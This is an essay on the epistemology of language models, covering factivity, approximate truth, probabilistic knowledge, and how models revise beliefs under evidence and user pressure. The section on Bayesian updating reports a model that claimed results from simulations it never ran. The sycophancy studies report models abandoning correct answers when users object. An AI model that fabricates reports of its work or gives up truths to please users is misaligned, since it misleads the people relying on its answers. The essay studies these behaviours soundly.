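Buckwalter and Turri (2020), in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*, tested whether ordinary speakers apply the word "knows" only to truths. They gave 829 people in the United States one short story each. In one of the five stories, an engineer called Drew is designing a structure to fit a foundation 9,910 inches long. Drew uses either the right figure or 9,905 inches. In some versions the structure fits only if the figure is right to the inch, and in others it fits if the figure is within 10 inches.

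Participants rated their agreement with "Drew knows the length of the foundation" from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They also rated whether his figure was false and whether it was good enough. The average ratings for knowledge across all five stories were:

| Answer | Some error allowed | Exact answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6.14 | 6.32 |
| False but close | 4.41 | 3.35 |

People were more willing to credit Drew with knowledge when his wrong figure was good enough for the job. Their judgements of truth and of adequacy predicted their judgements of knowledge about equally well, and together explained 58% of the variation.

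Participants may have been describing how things seemed to Drew, much as the survivor of a plane crash may say "I knew I was going to die" without meaning it literally. In a second experiment, 405 new participants therefore chose whether a man "knows" the cost of a ticket or "only thinks he knows" it. About nine in ten chose "knows" when his figure was true, 62% when it was false but close enough, and 35% when it was false and he needed the exact price.

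Buckwalter and Turri suggest that truth is typical of knowledge but not required for it, just as flight is typical of birds although ostriches can't fly. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and the evidence is fairly weak. The average rating of 4.41 is only just on the side of agreement, and in the second experiment 38% of participants still didn't credit the man whose figure was close enough with knowledge.

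The wording of the test sentence is a bigger problem, because "Drew knows the length" doesn't specify what Drew knows. A participant could agree with it because Drew knows the length to within 10 inches, which is all he needs, and that would be knowledge of a truth. "Drew knows that the foundation is 9,905 inches long" would test factivity directly, and it sounds much worse. Buckwalter and Turri list more specific sentences of this kind as something to test next. They could reply that participants called Drew's figure false, but participants can consistently do that and still credit him with a rough idea that is true.

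### Errors built into eyesight

Bricker agrees that most everyday approximations are compatible with factivity. Someone who says it is 75°F outside doesn't believe it is exactly 75 degrees. Bricker calls such beliefs "truly approximate" rather than approximately true. He therefore looks for beliefs that are precise enough to be false.

Bricker's main example comes from vision. In a 2001 experiment by Sheth and Shimojo, people used a computer mouse to mark where a target had briefly appeared on a screen. They consistently placed it too close to the point they were looking at, typically by a few degrees or less. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree is about a centimetre. Other experiments have found the same bias, which seems to be a general feature of human vision. If someone believes that a cup is *there*, and "there" refers to a place a centimetre from the cup, the belief is false. Yet we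 would ordinarily say that the person knows where the cup is. Bricker argues that the belief can't be a vague one that includes the cup's true position, because it has to explain why the person consistently points to one side.

This last step is doubtful. Suppose the person takes the cup to be within three centimetres of a certain point, and that point is one centimetre from the cup. They will point a centimetre off, as the experiment found, but their belief is true. A range can be centred on the wrong value and still contain the right one, as "between 40,000 and 60,000" does for the town.

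If knowledge isn't factive, it needs some other condition, since nobody thinks that people can know just any falsehood. Buckwalter and Turri require that an answer represent the truth well enough for the purpose at hand. Bricker objects with an example. Anna wants to walk up a Scottish glen to a waterfall that she believes is 60 miles away. She packs accordingly and reaches it easily, because it is only 12 miles away. Her belief served her purpose, but it was so far from the truth that it would be odd to say she knew the distance. Bricker would instead require a very high degree of truthlikeness, which excludes Anna's belief, but he doesn't say how high the threshold is.

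### Believing that it is about 50,000

The other option is to keep factivity and deny that the person believes the false claim. In *Knowing the facts, alternative and otherwise*, Littlejohn (2023) defends factivity against arguments from approximation. He thinks these arguments rest on mistakes about the attitude a rational scientist takes to a rough figure and about the standards for deciding whether the figure is true.

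Both points apply to the town. An official who writes "50,000" in a report wouldn't bet that a count would give exactly that number, so the official doesn't believe the exact claim. And if we relax our standards enough to say the official knows that the population is 50,000, we will usually be just as willing to say that this is true. There is a hint of this in the experiment with Drew, where Bricker notices that participants also rated the false answers as truer when they were good enough for the job.

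If a language model gives a credence of 0.02 to the figure being exactly 50,000 and 0.9 to its being between 49,000 and 51,000, then the second claim is the better candidate for what the model believes, whatever number it outputs. That claim is true, so factivity doesn't prevent the model from knowing it.

Someone who estimates a quantity can know that it falls within a range, but there is a limit to how narrow that range can be. Timothy Williamson gives the example of someone who judges the size of a stadium crowd by eye. They can know that there are more than a few thousand people but can't know the exact number. On Williamson's account, an inexact method gives knowledge only with a margin for error, which means that the claim must also be true in the cases that the method can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose that a model's population estimates can be off by 1,000 and that a town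 has slightly more than 50,000 people. The model can't know that the population is more than 50,000, because it would have believed the same thing had the population been 49,900. It can know that the population is between 40,000 and 60,000.

A harder case is a model that actually believes the figure is exactly 50,000 and deduces from this that the town has between 40,000 and 60,000 inhabitants. The traditional view, which Littlejohn also defends, is that nobody can gain knowledge by inferring a truth from a falsehood, and Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples support it. Shaffer (2021) retells one of them in *Can Knowledge Really Be Non-Factive?*. Smith has strong evidence that a colleague owns a Ford, and infers that either the colleague owns a Ford or a friend, Brown, is in Barcelona, with no idea where Brown is. The colleague is in fact driving a rental car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.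 Smith's conclusion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

In 2005 Ted Warfield offered a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion. A speaker counts 53 people in an audience of 52 and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. Most people think that the speaker knows this. The difference from Smith's case seems to be that the speaker's evidence also supports a true claim close to the false one, that there are about 53 people, and this claim is enough for the conclusion. Smith has no such claim to rely on. So a model with a false exact belief might still know the range, if the records behind the figure also support the range.

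### Knowing rival approximations

Shaffer argues that giving up factivity leads to contradictions. Suppose that Joe carefully measures a quantity and gets 5.6, when the true value is 5.600000000001. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the non-factive view, Joe knows that the value is 5.6.
2. Joe also knows that this is only approximately true, and that whatever is only approximately true is false.
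3. So he knows that the value is not 5.6.
4. So he knows that the value is 5.6 and is not 5.6.
5. In classical logic a contradiction entails every claim whatsoever. If Joe knows what he can see to follow from what he knows, he knows everything.

A defender of the non-factive view can resist the fourth step, which combines two things that Joe knows into one. Approximation gives an independent reason to be careful about this step, because small errors add up. If a carpenter takes each of ten planks to be 100 cm long when each is 100.9 cm, every measurement is within a centimetre, but the total is out by nine. So two claims may each be close enough to the truth to count as known when their combination isn't. This blocks the contradiction, but people constantly combine things they know, and they would then need to check each time that the result was still knowledge. Shaffer holds that even a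 non-factive logic of knowledge has to allow such combinations.

He also considers two measurements that disagree. If the true value is 5.6 and Joe gets 5.61 one day and 5.59 the next, the two results are equally close, so on the non-factive view Joe seems to know both, even though each rules out the other.

The factive view handles this much better. Suppose one survey puts the town's population at 50,000 and another at 50,424, and both methods are accurate to within 300. A model that reads both surveys can know that the population is between 49,700 and 50,300, and also that it is between 50,124 and 50,724. These claims are consistent, and together they put the population between 50,124 and 50,300, so the second survey narrows the range given by the first. The non-factive view instead credits the model with knowing two conflicting figures.

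Shaffer also objects that knowing a falsehood would violate safety, the condition that someone who knows a claim could not easily have believed it falsely. Many philosophers use this condition to rule out knowledge by luck, and any belief that is actually false fails it. This objection seems less serious, because the non-factive view could instead require that the person could not easily have been *far* from the truth, which would still rule out many lucky guesses.

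It also sounds odd to say "I know that the population is 50,000, but it isn't 50,000". If knowledge requires truth, the sentence contradicts itself, which is why it sounds odd. On the non-factive view, it could be accurate. A speaker would naturally say "I know that it's about 50,000" instead, and then what the speaker knows is true.

These arguments support keeping factivity, the principle that only truths can be known, and describing more carefully what people and models believe. Shaffer grants that approximations may belong to "knowledge-like states" that are useful without being knowledge. A model that believes the population is exactly 50,000 would be in such a state.

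### Knowing that something is 40% likely

If a model has a credence of 0.4 that the mayor is Jones, there is no obvious truth that it is in a position to know, since the mayor's identity is not a quantity that it could place within a range. But Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a credence can itself be knowledge, in the same sense that an ordinary belief can.

To make this work she changes what the content of a belief is. Philosophers usually treat a content as a set of ways the world could be, namely those in which the belief is true. Moss treats it as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every claim. The content of the model's credence is

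$$\{P : P(\text{Jones is the mayor}) = 0.4\}.$$

The content of "Jones is probably the mayor" is the set of probability functions that assign more than 0.5 to the claim that Jones is the mayor. The content of the ordinary belief that Jones is the mayor is a special case, the set of functions that assign the claim 1. On this account, a credence of 0.4 is not a full belief about something else, such as a frequency or an objective chance. A child can think that rain is likely without having any thoughts about frequencies.

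Moss holds that knowledge of probabilistic contents is still factive. If someone knows that it is 40% likely that Jones is the mayor, then it is 40% likely that Jones is the mayor. "True" here works much as it does in "It's true that it will probably rain", which adds little to "It will probably rain". A credence therefore doesn't have to match a number somewhere in the world to be true.

Luck can keep a probabilistic belief from being knowledge, just as it can with an ordinary belief. In an example from Moss's 2013 article *Epistemology Formalized*, Alice and her friend Bert take part in a psychology study, after which each participant gets a letter giving the probability that they find their friend attractive. Disgruntled lab assistants have been sending out fake letters telling nearly everyone that they probably do. Alice happens to get a genuine letter, which correctly says that she probably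 finds Bert attractive. Her high credence is correct and she has a good reason for it, but she could so easily have had a fake letter that she doesn't seem to know that she probably finds Bert attractive.

The main difficulty is deciding when a probabilistic content is true. Suppose that one model has read an old newspaper and gives a probability of 0.4 that Jones is the mayor, while another has also read last month's council minutes and gives 0.9. Both respond to their evidence as well as anyone could. If both have knowledge, Jones is 40% likely to be the mayor and also 90% likely, which can't both be right. Joe's two measurements raised the same problem. If the first model lacks knowledge because better evidence exists, then so does the second, because someone who has met the mayor has better evidence than either and would give a probability of 1 or 0. Neither model would then know anything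 probabilistic about the mayor.

One could instead say that 0.4 is right given the newspaper and 0.9 is right given the newspaper and the minutes. This removes the conflict, but it makes the known content look like an ordinary truth about what some evidence supports. Factivity then needs no special treatment, and it is less clear that Moss has found a new kind of knowledge. Her defenders can reply that someone may respond correctly to evidence without having any belief about evidence. That seems right about the child and the rain, but anyone who credits the child with knowledge still has to assume some body of evidence.

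### Why calibration is not enough for Moss's kind of knowledge

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the claims to which it gives 0.4 are true. This doesn't ensure that it meets Moss's conditions, because calibration is a property of a collection of claims and the conditions apply to a single credence. A model whose claims at 0.8 are well calibrated overall may, as in an earlier example, be right about only 65% of small towns. It doesn't know that a small town is 80% likely to have a station. A different mix of questions would have given it a worse record without changing how it formed this credence.

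Moss also holds that statistics about a group often don't provide knowledge, even probabilistic knowledge, about a member of it. She applies this to courts, where a jury may hear that most people in a crowd took part in a riot but have no evidence about the defendant specifically. The jurors can't know that the defendant is probably guilty if they have no reason to dismiss the possibility that the defendant is an exception. A model that gives every town a 0.8 probability of having a station, because 80% of towns have one, is in a similar position if there is some reason to think a particular town may be unusual, for example because it is on an island.

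Luck is also a problem. Suppose a model's 0.8 credence rests on a genuine timetable that it found among hundreds of forged ones. Even if the credence belongs to a perfectly calibrated set, it would still resemble Alice's.

A model could meet the conditions in a simple case. If a user says that someone will draw a ball at random from a bag of 40 blue balls and 60 red ones, a model may assign a credence of 0.4 to drawing blue. To call this knowledge, one would want to find that the credence comes from the description, that it rises to 0.6 when the numbers are swapped, and that the description is accurate for a reason other than luck. The model need not be well calibrated about anything else, so it could know how likely a blue ball is even if it is wildly overconfident about mayors.

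### Understanding through falsehoods

Catherine Elgin replaces knowledge with understanding as the main goal of inquiry. In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that a claim is acceptable if it is close enough to the truth for its purpose. She thinks we accept many claims without believing them, where accepting a claim means being willing to reason and act on it. Shaffer notes that Elgin doesn't say people can know falsehoods.

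Elgin's main evidence comes from science. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law helps students understand why halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure. Elgin calls such devices felicitous falsehoods. She argues that they work by exemplifying a feature they share with the real thing, as a paint sample exemplifies a colour. In her view, the law gives understanding even though it is false, and scientists don't need to excuse it or plan to replace it.

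Soazig Le Bihan replies to Elgin in *Partial Truth versus Felicitous Falsehoods* that the understanding Elgin credits to falsehood comes from partial truth. Suppose a planner's model of a town treats every household as having 2.3 members, which is false of every household. The planner uses the model to understand why 1,000 new homes will mean about 2,300 more people using the water supply. Elgin could call the model's assumption a felicitous falsehood, but the conclusion is supported by the claim that households have 2.3 members on average, which is true.

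The gas law is similar. At ordinary pressures the size of the molecules and their attraction to each other make very little difference, and this truth explains why the simplified law works. Physicists' theory of boiling is a harder case. Mathematically, a perfectly sharp change from liquid to gas appears only if one assumes infinitely many molecules, so the false assumption looks essential. Even so, a related claim is true. With as many molecules as a kettle holds, the change is too abrupt for any instrument to distinguish from a perfectly sharp one. So Le Bihan seems right about where the understanding comes from. Elgin is right that people often can't state the true part separately, and that they understand a good deal before they can.

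This reply works only if the true part is actually true. Da Costa and French's notion of partial truth, discussed in an earlier section, guarantees only that what is established so far doesn't rule a claim out, and a claim that names an invented mayor can meet that condition.

### Instrumental knowledge

Another way to allow for partial knowledge in models is to define it by ability. Yildirim and Paul (2023) do this in *From task structures to world models*, where they grant language models "instrumental knowledge" and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. As Goddu and colleagues summarise this account, a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it infers the structure of a task, and this structure may reflect abstract causal features of things in the world.

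Suppose a prompt lists "Spain, Madrid" and "France, Paris" and ends with "Italy". A model that continues with "Rome" has identified the task as naming capitals and has the ability to do it. Abilities come in degrees, so this kind of knowledge can be partial without raising any puzzle about false claims. A model that correctly names 180 capitals has more of this knowledge than one that names 90.

An ability requires some reliability, since a single good shot doesn't show that someone can shoot well. But whether a model is reliable depends on which task it is judged on. A model that always gives the town's outdated population is perfectly reliable at continuing old texts about the town, but it never gives the current figure. The network trained on orbits is a clearer example. It predicted positions almost flawlessly but had no usable grasp of the forces, so it had instrumental knowledge for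 that one task, with little worldly knowledge underlying it.

Goddu and colleagues would credit the ability to name capitals to the people who use the system. That is less convincing when a system chooses its own intermediate steps, but their objection still shows that success at a task doesn't settle who or what has the knowledge. The idea of instrumental knowledge also doesn't address luck, so we need to return to knowledge of particular claims.

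### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, wrote out five definitions of knowledge in a form that researchers could apply to a language model. They also asked 105 people how far they agreed with each one. About half of the respondents called themselves philosophers and just over a third called themselves computer scientists. The percentages below are those who chose the two agreeing or the two disagreeing options on a five-point scale:

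| A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| It is true, and the model believes it and can give a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| It is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
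| It is probably true and believed, and so are the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The survey used informal versions of these definitions, and the first left out the part about what follows. Respondents then answered two questions about language models. Among philosophers, 11% said that current models have knowledge and 54% said that they don't, while among computer scientists 34% said yes and 31% said no. More computer scientists (55%) than philosophers (24%) said that models could have knowledge in theory. Fewer computer scientists (7%) than philosophers (22%) said that non-human entities cannot know things at all.

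These are opinions from 2024 about the models of that time. The sample was small and came from mailing lists and personal contacts. It included around 38 computer scientists, so one person's answer changes that group's percentages by more than two points. The vote against the "knowledge bank" definition is also weak evidence about Williamson's own view. Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition to him, but it doesn't mention truth, and he holds that only truths can be known.

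They tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Because of this contradiction, the model didn't know the claim by the first definition. It did know it by the second, because it could explain the classification step by step, and by the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

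The first definition is too strict. Many zoologists would say in conversation that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't, and nobody would conclude that these zoologists don't know what a platypus is. People also don't believe most of what follows from their beliefs, since anyone who believed all the consequences of the basic laws of arithmetic would never need a proof. The second definition is too lenient. A model can write a correct explanation that played no part in producing its answer, and having a justification isn't enough for knowledge if the belief doesn't rest on it.

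### A right answer from a corrupted table

Suppose an official table lists the populations of 400 towns, but a file conversion error has moved the figures down by one row, so each town is listed with the figure for the town above it. One town has 50,212 inhabitants and, by coincidence, so does the town above it. A user gives the table to a model and asks for the first of these towns' population, and the model answers "50,212". The answer is true and the model has read the table correctly, but it would have been wrong about almost any other town.

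The model could satisfy all five of Fierro and colleagues' definitions of knowledge in this case, though few people would say it knows the claim. The claim is true and need not conflict with anything else the model believes. The model can justify the claim by citing an official table, and can be aiming only at the truth. Whatever follows from a true claim is also true. In explaining the fourth definition, Fierro and colleagues say that a person must reach the truth *because of* acting well, which would exclude this case, but their formal version omits that requirement.

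Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. Whether a belief based on the table is justified then depends on how we describe the process. If the process is reading official tables, and one in a thousand has a fault like this, it gives the right figure about 99.9% of the time, and the belief is justified. If the process is reading *this* table, it gives the right figure for perhaps one town in 400, and the belief isn't justified. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem.

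Researchers can inspect a language model's computation exactly, but that doesn't make the problem easier, because the model performs the same computation on a sound table as on a faulty one. The difference lies in the file, so researchers couldn't tell which description of the process is right even with complete access to the weights and activations.

On evidence-based accounts, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend, a belief is justified if it fits the evidence that someone has. Nothing in the table looks wrong, so the model's answer fits its evidence and is justified. These accounts then need a further condition to explain why the model doesn't know. They work better when the same table contains obvious errors, such as 1,200 inhabitants for a well-known capital and two million for a hamlet. The model then has evidence that something has gone wrong, so it is no longer justified if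 it ignores that evidence and answers anyway. Broad reliabilism doesn't distinguish the two cases unless it also counts the process of checking for such signs.

The evidence-based view is harder to apply when the model has no table and answers from its weights, because the training text is no longer available to it and it is hard to say what evidence it has. People are often in the same position. Most of us know that Paris is the capital of France but have forgotten how we learned it. Anyone who accepts that as knowledge can't reject a model's answer merely because the model has no source to cite. Reliability explains both cases more naturally, but a model's recall is much more reliable for famous capitals than for obscure towns, so the generality problem arises again.

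The most promising diagnosis of the corrupted table is that the model's success isn't due to its skill at finding the right figure. The model's answer is also unsafe. It could easily have been wrong, since a small difference in the other town's population would have made it false. Researchers can test a model for this in a way that they can't easily test a person. They can change the other town's figure to 31,000, run the model again from the same starting point and find that it now gives our town 31,000 inhabitants. They can also change our town's own figure, which the fault has moved to the row below, and find that the answer stays the same. Together, these results show that the model's answer depends on the other town's figure, not our town's.

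This test is harder to run on an answer that comes from training, because researchers would have to find the passages responsible and retrain the model without them or with altered versions. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to the training text behind it and using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable passages from unreliable ones. A positive result would be some evidence that a right answer isn't just luck. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the corrupted table was official, and a model that could recognise reliable sources would have relied on it.

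## Revising a representation when evidence arrives

Suppose a model knows that a town has a railway station, and a user then shows it a newspaper report that the station has closed. The model should become less confident. But if a single report would make it give up the claim, we might doubt that it ever knew the town had a station.

### Knowledge that one might have to give up

Saul Kripke devised an argument, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973, that knowledge should be closed to revision:

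1. If the model knows that the town has a station, then the town has one.
2. So any evidence that it has none is misleading.
3. The model can work this out, and it is sensible to ignore evidence that one knows to be misleading.
4. So the model should ignore the newspaper report.

This would justify being dogmatic about everything one knows. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before the model reads the report, it may know that any such report would be misleading. Afterwards, its grounds for believing in the station are no longer good enough, so it no longer knows that the report is misleading and can't dismiss it for that reason. This is true even if the newspaper made a mistake.

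Harman's reply fits fallibilism, the view that one can know something on evidence that leaves open the possibility of error. On this view, openness to revision doesn't count against knowledge. For example, a driver can know where their car is parked, even though they would have reason to reconsider if the police rang to say the car had been towed.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers as well as a man who knows the way. But he compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. He suggests that a true opinion becomes knowledge when its holder ties it down by working out why it is true.

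Fallibilism allows a belief to change in response to good evidence, and Plato requires it to withstand bad evidence. A model could change whenever it should by agreeing with every user, or withstand bad evidence by never changing an answer, but in neither case would it be responding to reasons.

### Bayes' rule and the martingale condition

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how far a credence should move. Suppose the model's credence in the station is 0.8, and it is about to look at an old timetable. If there is a station, the timetable has a 95% chance of listing the town. If there isn't, the chance is 20%, because a station might have closed since. Let $S$ be the claim that there is a station and $T$ the discovery that the timetable lists the town. Then

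$$P(S\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid S)P(S)}{P(T\mid S)P(S)+P(T\mid \neg S)P(\neg S)}=\frac{0.95\times0.8}{0.95\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=0.95.$$

If the town is missing from the timetable, the same calculation gives 0.2.

Before it looks, the model should assign an 80% probability to finding the town listed. Its credence therefore has an 80% chance of rising by 0.15 and a 20% chance of falling by 0.6, so the expected change is zero. This satisfies the martingale condition, which requires the current credence to equal the average of the possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. If the model predicts that its credence will reach 0.8 whatever it finds, it should move to 0.8 now.

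The condition applies to what the reasoner itself can expect. Someone who has already seen the timetable can predict whether the model's credence will rise or fall, and that doesn't make the model irrational.

### Minimal change

Bayes' rule applies to credences. For beliefs that are simply held or not held, the best-known theory is the AGM framework, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, sets out its eight postulates for revision, which are based on the idea of changing beliefs as little as possible. Among other things, they require that the revised beliefs include the new information, that they are consistent if the new information is, and that no earlier belief is lost if the new information is consistent with what one already believed.

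Suppose a model believes that the town has a station, a bus depot and no airport. It then learns that the town lacks either a station or a depot. One method that obeys the postulates, Dalal's, looks for the possibilities that fit the news and differ from the old picture on the fewest points. There are two, one without the station and one without the depot. The model should now believe that the town has exactly one of the two and, as before, no airport. A cruder method, full-meet revision, obeys the postulates as well, but in this case it would keep only the news and forget about the airport. The postulates therefore allow many ways to revise, and choosing among them requires a ranking of possibilities by plausibility. (Dalal's method counts points of difference, so it also inherits Miller's problem about which points to count.)

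AGM always accepts new information, so it doesn't protect against bad evidence. If a user writes "There is no station", the model must believe this if it treats the claim itself as the new information, but it can keep its belief in the station if the new information is only that a user wrote the claim. Which of these counts as the new information has to be decided before AGM can be applied.

Minimal revision isn't always the best way to learn the truth either. Aravanis cites results by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets on methods that receive a long series of observations. Under suitable assumptions, a method that discards the possibilities the evidence rules out can learn the truth whenever any method could, but minimal revision sometimes fails where another method could succeed.

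### Updating within a conversation

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models with up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. The researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. They also measure how probable that remark is if the speaker is a fan of Austen and if the speaker is a fan of Shakespeare, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the odds should move.

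Over 6,460 comparisons, the actual and predicted changes had a correlation of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the correlation generally rose with model size. But even the best of the listed models changed its odds less than half as much, on a logarithmic scale, as its own probabilities required. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were as text. The credences are token probabilities, so the experiment mainly tests what a model predicts a person would write next.

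Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked newer models for explicit probabilities in two tasks. In the first, twenty questions, the model had to identify an animal. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer, then compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after the whole series of answers. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the chance of every result, so only one set of final probabilities was correct.

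Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed from Bayes' rule after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. In a harder version of ProteinWorld that needed a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it did about as well as the ideal reasoner.

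These results overturn the view that language models can't update by Bayes' rule. ProteinWorld is weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because a model can apply the rule to numbers it is given without believing them, as a statistician can. The game with animals is closer to revising a belief, because the model had to supply its own estimates, but its updates matched Bayes' rule less exactly there. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that successful updating doesn't reveal where a model's understanding of causes comes from.

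Filbry and colleagues also found that models were far more coherent within a conversation than across conversations. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke the laws of probability in over half of cases for almost every model and law tested. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. So a model may revise well during a conversation even though it doesn't have a single set of credences across all its conversations.

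### Reasoning that drifts

A model can also change its mind just by thinking. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues tested whether such changes obey the martingale condition. They gave six models forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a conclusion, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line,

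$$\text{change in credence}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{credence before}.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the martingale score. It would be zero if nobody could predict the changes from the starting credence. At a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves 0.06 further upwards at each step than one that starts at 0.2, so each tends to become more convinced of its initial view.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned on its own. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for disputed opinions. Instructing the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

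A positive score could also arise because a model starts out more cautious than its evidence warrants, so that good reasoning pushes its high credences up and its low ones down. The fault would then lie in the starting credence rather than the reasoning. But set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts, which one wouldn't expect if the reasoning were correcting excessive caution. The study didn't find the same link for the papers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study did not systematically cover models trained to reason at length.

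### When a user objects

A user's objection can be evidence. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection should halve the odds that the answer is right. A credence of 0.95 falls only to 0.90, so the model should keep its answer. A credence of 0.6 falls to 0.43, so it should switch. The number of answers a model changes therefore can't show by itself whether it is too compliant. *BASIL* (2025) proposes to judge such changes by asking a model for its own estimates and using Bayes' rule to calculate the credence they imply.

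In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how objections affect the answers of eleven recent models, using about 760,000 trials. In each trial, the user added one line to a conversation that already contained an answer, and the model answered again. Huang and Zhang repeated the trial without that line to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

In tests on 240 short moral stories, a contrary opinion and a bare challenge often swayed different models. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5. Across the models, the effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts were divided than on those where they were unanimous, which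 is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. But a fairly confident opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate by 17.5 points even on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated a contrary opinion. It did so by redoing the sum. It showed numerical working in 15% of its replies when nobody objected and in 70 to 91% under most polite objections. At least 84% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Both models ran without a separate reasoning stage, so they might do better with one.

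One of the experiments comes close to testing Plato's suggestion. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with text of their own. When the text contained only the correct result, objections raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by 17 to 32 points. When the text also contained the full calculation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. A calculation with one planted mistake also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer, but the effect was weaker. Under two forms of challenge, Sonnet 4.6 corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. So reasoning made the model more likely to keep its answer, and sound reasoning did this better than faulty reasoning. The evidence is limited, because the experiment used 21 problems and a repeat on new ones was inconclusive. In the moral stories, padding that described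 careful thought but contained no argument kept the model from abandoning a verdict nearly as well as a real rationale did, which suggests that length and tone can account for some of the effect.

Other experiments found less self-correction. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges made models drop correct answers but did not make them fix wrong ones. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers and false counter-claims changed 15 to 34%.

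### Supplied documents

Documents are usually better evidence than a frown, and a model that searches for them needs to tell the two apart. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both of the things that fallibilism and the *Meno* ask for. When one of four small models answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The averages over four sets of questions were:

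| Model | Dropped a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, given a reference note | Corrected it, given the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned right answers without good reason more often than they corrected wrong ones when given good reason. The comparison is a little unfair, since the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it. All four models gave less weight to a note when it was presented as the user's opinion, which is reasonable up to a point, because reference works are usually more reliable than a user's opinion.

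Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of claims to check, this cut Llama 3.1's rate of giving way by 33 points, but also cut its rate of correcting itself by about 50. Training the models both to resist pressure and to correct themselves helped, though each model still failed to improve at both on at least one set of questions. The researchers also found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same parts of the network. Stability and openness therefore compete in these small models, though Bayes' rule doesn't require them to. Sonnet 4.6 showed a good deal of both on arithmetic.

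Passages can also mislead a model. *From Evidence to Belief* reports that giving GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, correct worked solutions to school mathematics problems raised its average stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.998. Solutions full of errors also raised its confidence, to 0.93, while the model's accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. When the working was wrong but happened to end in the right answer, its confidence was 0.99. It treated the presence of a solution as a reason for confidence, whatever the solution contained. GPT-4o did better, and became slightly less confident when the solutions were wrong.

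### Further training and direct editing

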